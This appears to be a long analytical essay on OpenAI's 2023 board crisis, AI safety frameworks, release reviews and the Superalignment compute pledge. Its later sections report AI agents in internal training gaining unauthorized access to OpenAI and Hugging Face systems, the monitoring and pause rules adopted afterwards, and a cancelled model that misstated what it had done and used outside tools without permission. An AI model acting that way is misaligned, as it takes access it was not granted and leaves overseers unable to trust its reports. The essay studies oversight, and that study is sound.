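Over the same weekend the directors considered merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which said the company was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. By Sutskever's account, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who help run Anthropic, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but none of the other directors opposed it, and Toner seemed the most supportive.

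OpenAI's lawyer pointed out in the deposition that Toner and Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, had both once been associated with Open Philanthropy. Those connections are a reason to look harder at the merger talks, but they are not evidence that anyone planned a merger before the dismissal. The account also comes from one participant, who disliked the plan and was recalling it two years later.

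Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote, but it had a lot to lose. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI," GeekWire reported. He could not get a clear explanation from the directors and thought the affair was "amateur city," according to Courthouse News. He feared a mass departure of staff, and he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ them, according to The American Bazaar's account of his testimony. On Sunday Microsoft promised jobs there to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow.

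That Sunday Altman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by Monday afternoon Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, was calling on Shear to quit, and other backers were looking into legal action against the board. Nearly all the staff signed a letter telling the directors to resign. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her bring Altman back.

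The directors agreed on Tuesday to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new three-person board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and Microsoft got a nonvoting observer. It was a lopsided compromise. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. In his message to staff on returning, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

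### Acting on several sides

On the day of the vote, Murati and Sutskever would have been counted among Altman's opponents. By Monday both had signed the letter demanding his return, with Murati's name first.

Murati's conduct is the hardest to understand. She had supplied most of the memo's evidence and had agreed to become interim CEO. Toner testified that Murati then became "remarkably passive" and did not want to tell her own team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered. According to Toner, Murati would not stay on in the role unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she did not see that her own support would do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and did not realize how much they depended on her.

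The exhibits Field describes show that after the board dismissed Altman and made Murati chief executive, she used the position to bring him back. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. She reported on the board's mood ("Sam this is very bad"), told him she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision, and confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. She also asked Nadella for a public statement of support because she was afraid of losing researchers to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis or to Musk.

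Murati's actions can be read as consistent. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She could have held those concerns and still thought that losing him overnight, along with most of the staff, would be worse. Her interests had also changed when she went from being a chief technology officer with a difficult superior to being an interim chief executive who had to hold the company together.

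Sutskever changed sides more openly. He recalled that an article Toner published in October 2023 criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at least once he told Altman that he would support removing her from the board. In November he voted with her to dismiss Altman. Three days later, while still a director, he publicly apologized and signed the staff letter. He testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him all weekend to change his position.

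D'Angelo gets less attention, but he may have changed his position the most. He probably asked for the memo, and he voted for the dismissal. By Sunday, according to Altman's texts, he was trying to get the other directors to accept a settlement, though Altman and Nadella rejected the version offered. He was the only one of the four to keep a board seat.

### Who signed the letter, and what they stood to lose

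Published counts of the signatures range from about 500 to more than 750, mostly because people kept signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported around 500 signatures by Monday morning and updated the count to more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times reported 747 out of 770 employees by the end of that day. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725," and Field gives more than 750 for the following days. Reports also differed on the size of the staff, with one early report putting it at 700. It is safe to say that over 700 of about 770 employees signed, and if 747 is right, 97 percent of the company had signed.

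The employees who signed the letter threatened to resign but had not yet done so. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's subsidiary. A few lines later, they wrote that they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. The Irish Times' source said the directors were ready to find out whether the staff meant it. Murati had told Altman overnight that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

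The employees' threat to leave was believable because leaving had become easy. Microsoft had promised everyone a job, the head of Salesforce was publicly offering to match researchers' salaries, and an investor described rivals as "crawling all over" OpenAI's people. Under Gehlbach's model, employees should have the most influence in this situation, when they can back voice with a credible threat of exit.

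OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Because the company was private, they could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and depended on occasional tender offers, in which an investor agrees to buy shares from staff at a set price. That November, Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Thrive was also leading the investors' effort to bring him back. The sale went ahead after he returned.

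Employees with shares to sell therefore had a strong reason to sign but a much weaker reason to leave, because the shares would lose most of their value if everyone left. The best outcome for them was that the threat would work without anyone having to leave, and it did. But employees would also have signed if they admired Altman, thought the directors had behaved badly, or were afraid of standing out. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Because nearly everyone signed, it is impossible to tell these motives apart from the number of signatures.

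### Why the board did it

The closest thing to an official finding is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board commissioned in December 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, saying that the previous directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Altman rejoined the board the same day.

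The review deserves weight because it had access to documents, but Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the settlement that had reinstated Altman, and the staff letter had suggested Taylor by name. Sutskever, who had little motive to flatter them, testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The findings partly defended the old board. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to Daily Journal, and the lawyers concluded that its brief public statement had accurately given its reasons.

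Toner denied a common guess at the time, that a technical advance had frightened the directors (Fortune, 2024). WilmerHale likewise found that the board's decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Lightcap had told staff much the same in a memo on the first weekend, though he was in no position to know the directors' reasons.

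Safety did play a part in the crisis. Several of Altman's alleged misstatements concerned safety checks, including the approvals for GPT-4 and, in Murati's sworn account, whether a later model needed a safety review at all (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A part-time board cannot test models itself, so it cannot oversee safety if the chief executive misreports which checks have taken place, even when every current product is harmless. The evidence that Altman had misreported them was uneven, however. Sutskever's memo accused him of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the company's deployment safety board, but Sutskever admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through it or whether Altman had been for or against that.

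The best-supported explanation is a breakdown of trust. The directors gave this reason on the day they fired Altman, and WilmerHale accepted it. Toner repeated it in court, describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause." McCauley also testified to concerns about his truthfulness. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

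Hardly anyone disputes that the directors stopped trusting Altman. WilmerHale's summary does not resolve whether they were right to. It found that his conduct did not require dismissal, but he could still have misled them. Toner and McCauley seem to have read the finding that way. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) reported their reply that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight "should be unacceptable."

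Sutskever instead criticized the process, which he said "was rushed because the board was inexperienced." Plenty of evidence supports this. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. They did not expect to destabilize the company. Afterwards they would not explain their decision, and the staff complained in their letter that they had never received any written evidence. The directors had 52 pages of it, but most of the screenshots came from Murati, and publishing them would have exposed her just after the board had put her in charge. Once she declined to speak up, the directors had little evidence they could use.

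Some of what looks like inexperience was secrecy that the directors needed to get the vote. All four had to agree, and Sutskever believed that Altman would break up the group if he heard about the plan. Consulting Microsoft or the other executives would have meant telling people who were close to Altman. But the secrecy also made the dismissal very hard to defend afterward. More experienced directors might have lined up a willing successor and prepared a public explanation in advance, but they would also have struggled to know whom to trust.

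Financial self-interest explains the staff letter better than it explains the dismissal. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held no equity in OpenAI. Altman testified that he had only an indirect interest, through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Sutskever did own shares, but he testified under oath that on the Saturday after the dismissal, two days before he signed the letter, he was not worried about losing them. His lawyer would not let him say what they were worth. When he testified, he still held a stake, which had risen in value since he left OpenAI in 2024, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those are reasons for caution about his explanation of why he signed, although in the same deposition he also stood by his memo as his view at the time. Microsoft had the clearest financial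 interest, and Nadella made little effort to hide it.

### A verdict on the calendar

The trial ended without settling whom the public should believe. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

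So the verdict neither clears Altman of deceiving his board nor supports the directors. Even a verdict on the merits might not have helped much, because the claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves, and the dismissal came up mainly as evidence of Altman's character. The trial's lasting product is the testimony, which anyone can still weigh.

### Three models of one dismissal

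The one-actor model does not explain OpenAI's behavior that weekend well. Viewed as a single agent, the company dismissed its chief executive on Friday and took him back on Tuesday, having learned little more about his honesty. Some directors did learn what consequences the dismissal would have, but using that to explain the reversal is the kind of rationale that Allison warned anyone can construct afterward. It also cannot account for Sunday, when the board was hiring Shear while its own interim chief executive was rehiring Altman, because no single set of aims would explain both.

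An outsider who treated Microsoft as one actor would have predicted its moves quite well. Nadella wanted to keep access to Altman's team and OpenAI's technology, prepared for Altman to end up at either company, and said publicly that Microsoft would benefit in both cases. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) noted that Altman's reinstatement followed Microsoft's announcement of jobs for all OpenAI employees. This sequence does not prove that the offer caused the reinstatement, but the offer removed the main risk to staff of threatening to quit. Microsoft may also have had internal disputes, but there was no lawsuit over them to bring them to light.

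The routine model is most useful for explaining why the directors knew so little. Their information came from the managers they were supposed to supervise, so they learned of the GPT-4 approvals late and of Murati's complaints through Sutskever. After the crisis, the new board set up a whistleblower hotline, a routine meant to fix this problem. The bylaws also supplied a quick procedure for removing a director, which the four used, but OpenAI had no comparable procedure for keeping the company running the day after. The model doesn't explain the staff letter, because no standing procedure produces 500 signatures in a weekend. The one routine that should have helped the directors was the purple box that every shareholder had signed, but it didn't help because the staff also claimed to be defending the mission.

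The bargaining model explains the result best. The directors could decide who was chief executive, but the staff could stop the company from working by quitting, which Microsoft had made easy. The settlement also looks like a bargain, with board seats and an investigation traded for Altman's return. But bargaining power alone doesn't explain why the three remaining directors gave in. They still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides, and at least one of them had said that losing the company could be consistent with its mission. Someone who believed that should have been the least affected by a threat to destroy OpenAI.

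Applying the model also requires knowing what each person wants, and in November 2023 the participants did not know this themselves. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and worked there for almost eight years, yet when asked whether he had expected employees to cheer Altman's removal, he said that he had not, but that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way."

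## How companies decide whether a model is safe to release

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023, a month after Altman returned. The directors who dismissed him had relied on managers to tell them which safety checks had taken place. A safety framework puts the checks in writing, so anyone, including a director, can at least ask whether a given check happened. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. These documents are the best public evidence of how a release review is supposed to work, and court testimony and press reports give some idea of how often companies follow them.

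### From test results to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is rated Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before launch, and a Critical one needs them while it is still in development.

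Staff begin with automated tests. If the model reaches a preset score on one, it may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from across the company. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. For a model rated High, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

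OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, so the safety group cannot stop a release. He or his designee also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI specifies that its leaders can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster." The group must also try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible." A safety reviewer who wants to delay a launch therefore has to persuade the person who appointed her, who may already have promised customers a date.

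The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Two months before the framework came out, OpenAI (2025) said the committee itself had authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Neither document requires the board's approval before a launch.

A model can't be released without the chief executive's approval. He may launch it while the Safety Advisory Group is still deliberating, and his decision stands unless the directors reverse it. That power is only useful if the directors hear about the decision in time. If they object after a launch, they can have the model withdrawn, but they can't undo what people have already done with it.

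In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The written justification is a substantive addition because investigators can check it later, but the new document refers readers to the old one on who makes the decision. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, so a chief executive who accepts a risk against his reviewers' advice and records his reasons may not have violated anything.

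Competitors' releases can also affect the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The framework's wording is narrower. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it can confirm the facts, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the chief executive makes the final judgment about whether they hold, probably while losing customers to that rival.

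It is also less clear who runs the tests at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different risks. Under the routine model, this division matters because units tend to notice what they are assigned to look for. An AI model that is moderately good at both hacking and AI research might worry neither specialist, leaving Jain or the Safety Advisory Group to put the two findings together.

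### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledged that its pair of reports parallels an arrangement at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the report on a model's capabilities went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, both of whom worked for the company, and they decided together whether to proceed. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. As at OpenAI, the launch could go ahead without a response from the directors. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of the policy, and TIME reported that it had dropped the company's pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

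Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, once a model had reached one of the danger levels the company tracks, general release required a corporate governance body to find the written argument for the model's safety adequate. Release had to wait until a body made that decision, which is a stricter default than OpenAI's. But the company named several councils only as examples of bodies that might do the review, so outsiders could not tell which council would decide about a particular model, or what would happen if two councils disagreed.

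METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features the policies share include conditions for halting development and mechanisms for internal and external oversight. But a shared feature can mean very little, and Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each company had actually committed to.

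The SaferAI team assessed twelve frameworks in December 2025. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored each company on all of them, giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. Decision-making was one of six parts of the risk governance category, where the median score was 20 percent. A company that adopted the best of its peers' practices would have scored 75 percent on governance. The gap between that score and the median was the largest of the four categories, which suggests that companies could improve their decision procedures substantially without waiting for new science.

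Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Scores for independent checks were even lower than those for decision-making. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

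The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice, and the team acknowledged that scoring involved judgment. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a written commitment may not match what people do. OpenAI's framework, for example, states plainly that the chief executive decides. A scorer should give credit for that clarity, but someone worried about commercial pressure might reasonably prefer a company with vaguer documents that usually follows its reviewers' advice.

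### Getting around the review

OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft, which the directors mentioned in their complaints about Altman, was called the deployment safety board. Major releases needed its approval, and the disputes about it concern models that were never submitted to it or that people said didn't need to be.

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is the clearer case. When The New York Times reported it in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that it had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft had the model and its own launch plans, so the test could go ahead without anyone at OpenAI overruling a safety reviewer.

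The second case depends on Murati's word. She testified under oath that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, and that this was not true. Altman has attributed his disputes with the old directors to misunderstandings. Sutskever's memo made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, but it relied so heavily on Murati that it is not independent evidence. If her account is right, the chief executive could have exempted a model from the review with one false statement, and only someone who checked with the lawyers would have found out.

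OpenAI's current framework partly addresses this problem. When it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and this is one of the few questions on which it has the final say. A lawyer's opinion, or a false claim that a lawyer gave one, would not settle the question. But someone still has to tell the group that the model exists and that its status is unclear.

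A safety review can also be too rushed to matter. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed catastrophic-risk testing of GPT-4o, launched that May, into about a week. Employees said that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the tests were completed and met the company's obligations, but that the schedule had been tight and the team was rethinking its approach.

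Both sides may be right about GPT-4o. The staff ran the required tests, and the results were within limits, but the party invitations suggest that nobody had seriously prepared for a bad result. If the tests had gone badly on the fifth day, the safety staff would have had to argue for an expensive delay with hardly any time to check their findings. Delay was therefore a much less realistic option in practice than in the written procedure.

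The Decoder covered later reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. This explanation is fair if the automated tests are good, but the approach also means that a typical release gets less human attention.

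### Odd traffic in May, an audit in July

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations gained unauthorized access to parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

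On the one-actor model, OpenAI knew about the problem in May, because some of its staff had seen the evidence. But the people who could have halted the training did not know there was a reason to. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe engineers who failed to recognize what they were looking at, and do not describe anyone suppressing bad news, which fits the routine model. In 1962, by contrast, McCone's deputy understood the telegrams and chose not to circulate them. Better protection for whistleblowers would not have helped much in May, since nobody yet had a warning to give.

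In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain level of ability. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

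Under the August rule, work stops after a puzzling observation unless someone can show that the observation is harmless. In May, such an observation changed nothing until someone worked out what it meant. Engineers therefore no longer need to understand a threat, or win an argument about it, before they act. The rule also lets people far below the chief executive stop work for this narrow purpose. It is not yet clear how they will use that authority when the activity is an important training run and one of the three teams on the call wants it to finish.

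The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If Cyert and March are right about slack, it is a likely target for cuts the next time computing power runs short.

A release review could not have caught any of this, because nobody was releasing the models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had warned a year earlier that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, with almost no governance of that use, and proposed a separate board to supervise it. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered some agents that the company deploys only internally, but most of its procedure leads up to a launch. This gap in coverage matters more as the strongest models spend longer inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some staff already doubt these models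 can ever be released safely.

OpenAI has been moving its checks earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It was still working on the framework for doing this, and it described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release.

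That same month, outside evaluators began working inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes a protocol for resolving disputes. Their presence should help with the problem from May, because an evaluator who has seen similar traffic elsewhere may recognize what it means. The program does less to change who makes the decisions. Just before it began, Rosenbacke and colleagues observed that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

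### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its framework to a very dangerous model in August 2026, when it concluded on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. In this situation, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework also states that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical capability.

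OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads stopped until they could meet a new security standard, while others that already met it continued. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on whether the new standard counts as the Critical safeguards that the framework called for, and on whether "cannot rule out" triggers the rule at all. OpenAI could make a reasonable case on both points, but nobody outside the company was responsible for judging it.

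Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The people deciding about Astra were therefore making up part of the procedure as they went along, so OpenAI's established routine is a poor guide to how they behaved in a situation it had left to be planned for later.

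OpenAI had planned to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal on September 28, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the company had canceled the release because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

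The cancellation is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's internal reviewers can prevent a launch. OpenAI cancelled only weeks before the launch date, even though the model was more capable than earlier ones. A company looking for a way to launch could probably have found one, because dishonesty toward users is not one of the three dangers with its own threshold in the framework and affects a release mainly through the Safeguards Report. But the cancellation came at the end of a summer of incidents across the industry, when another one would have been particularly embarrassing. A cancellation in a quiet year, with a rival ahead, would be stronger evidence.

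Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask companies for more than a canceled launch. They want companies to publish the name of the person who owns each decision, the date an arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop mechanism that has been used or tested. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. This would include cases where a reviewer got a test repeated or a feature removed, which may never appear in the news.

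### Three reviewers and two questions

A group of reviewers can fail to have one view of whether a model is safe, even if they all have the same information, enough time and no commercial motive. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, which they call the discursive dilemma.

Say that a company may release a model only if its capabilities are within limits and its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's rule for models rated High came close to this before Astra, because it had not yet specified any safeguards that would have made a Critical model acceptable. Three reviewers read the two reports and reach these conclusions:

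| | Capabilities within limits? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three reviewers are each consistent, but their majority views contradict each other. Two accept that the capabilities are within limits, and two accept that the safeguards are adequate. Together these views imply release, yet two reviewers oppose it. If the group votes on each report and draws the conclusion that follows, the company releases the model. If the group votes only on release, the company doesn't. The reviewers' opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the voting procedure decided the outcome, perhaps without realizing it.

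If each reviewer were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of answers, independently of the others, 6 of the 64 possible sets of opinions would produce the dilemma, or about 9 percent. With a much larger group, the figure rises toward 25 percent. Real reviewers share evidence and talk to one another, so these figures are only a rough indication that the dilemma is not very rare. It should be most common for borderline models, which are already the hardest to decide on.

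Which voting procedure is more cautious depends on the release rule, and the effect reverses when either condition is enough for release. OpenAI has a rule of this form too, since a model can be released if it is below the High threshold or if its safeguards are adequate for a High model. Suppose A thinks the model is below High but has weak safeguards, B thinks it is High but well protected, and C thinks it is High and badly protected. A and B both favor release. But majorities hold that the model is High and that its safeguards are inadequate, so voting on each report separately blocks the launch, while a single vote on release allows it.

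Better voting rules cannot remove the difficulty entirely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can accept every consistent combination of opinions, give all members equal weight, treat every question the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments, so a company must give up at least one of these properties. A company might let any reviewer block a release by rejecting either condition, which removes the inconsistency in the first example but causes more delays. OpenAI gives up equal weight, since the chair settles whatever the Safety Advisory Group cannot, and the chief executive can then overrule the chair.

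Reviewers who understand the procedure can also exploit it. In the first example, B is content with the model's capabilities but thinks the safeguards are too weak. Under report-by-report voting, she would lose if she voted honestly. If she pretends to doubt the capabilities too, the majority on that question disappears and the release is blocked, as she thinks it should be. But the record will then show that the group was worried about the model's capabilities, and the engineers may spend the next month on more capability tests without improving the safeguards.

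## Safety researchers who leave, and what their leaving changes

The reviewers who vote on a release can judge only the tests and safeguards that already exist. Research teams build many of these, often years before a launch, and a company can weaken such a team without ever overruling it. The team needs computing power for its experiments, skilled people to design them, and a leader whom the top executives listen to and who can defend its budget when chips are scarce. It also needs a say in schedules, because even excellent testers cannot fit a month-long study into the week or so that OpenAI allowed for GPT-4o.

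These advantages tend to rise and fall together. Chips let a team produce results, which attract recruits and give its leader something to show the chief executive. In July 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team had a famous leader and a large public promise of chips, but ten months later it no longer existed.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The plan depended on that computing power, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."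 Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The team never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. About six people who knew its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had only an ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. They also said executives routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, the extra chips that researchers can ask for between budget meetings. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

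Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. Murati had complained a year earlier that revenue was OpenAI's top goal, and she often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. As chief technology officer, she also had to ration chips among teams that all wanted more. Her case fits Allison's rule that the position people take on an issue depends on the job they hold.

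It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown a breach before 2027.

OpenAI promised safety a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not of whatever it would own later. Even on a generous reading of the promise, safety's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added computing power. If the total doubled every year (an invented rate), a steady fifth of the 2023 amount would be 20 percent of the total at the start, 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three.

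In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators that its pledge of chips had always covered safety work throughout the company and that it was still keeping the pledge. Altman repeated, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that at least 20 percent would go to safety efforts "across the entire company."

The original announcement partly supports Altman. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute," so the chips were not meant for that team alone. They were, however, reserved for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. Under Altman's wording, safety tests on next month's chatbot would count toward the 20 percent. That promise is much easier to keep, but without figures an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept even that.

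### After Sutskever

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work or helped run the team after that, although he did not formally leave until the following May. They said he was the only member with enough standing in the company to win an argument about computing power. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

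The two accounts suggest different explanations. If the shortage began after November, the promise depended on Sutskever's bargaining position and lapsed when he lost it. If it began in July, Sutskever could not get the chips even while he was a founder, a director and the chief scientist, and the simpler conclusion is that OpenAI's leaders never wanted to provide what they had announced. Either way, nobody had written the pledge into the quarterly budget as a fixed amount, so routine budgeting did not protect it. Dated records of each request and each answer would settle much of this if they also covered other research teams, because managers who refused everybody's requests were probably just short of chips.

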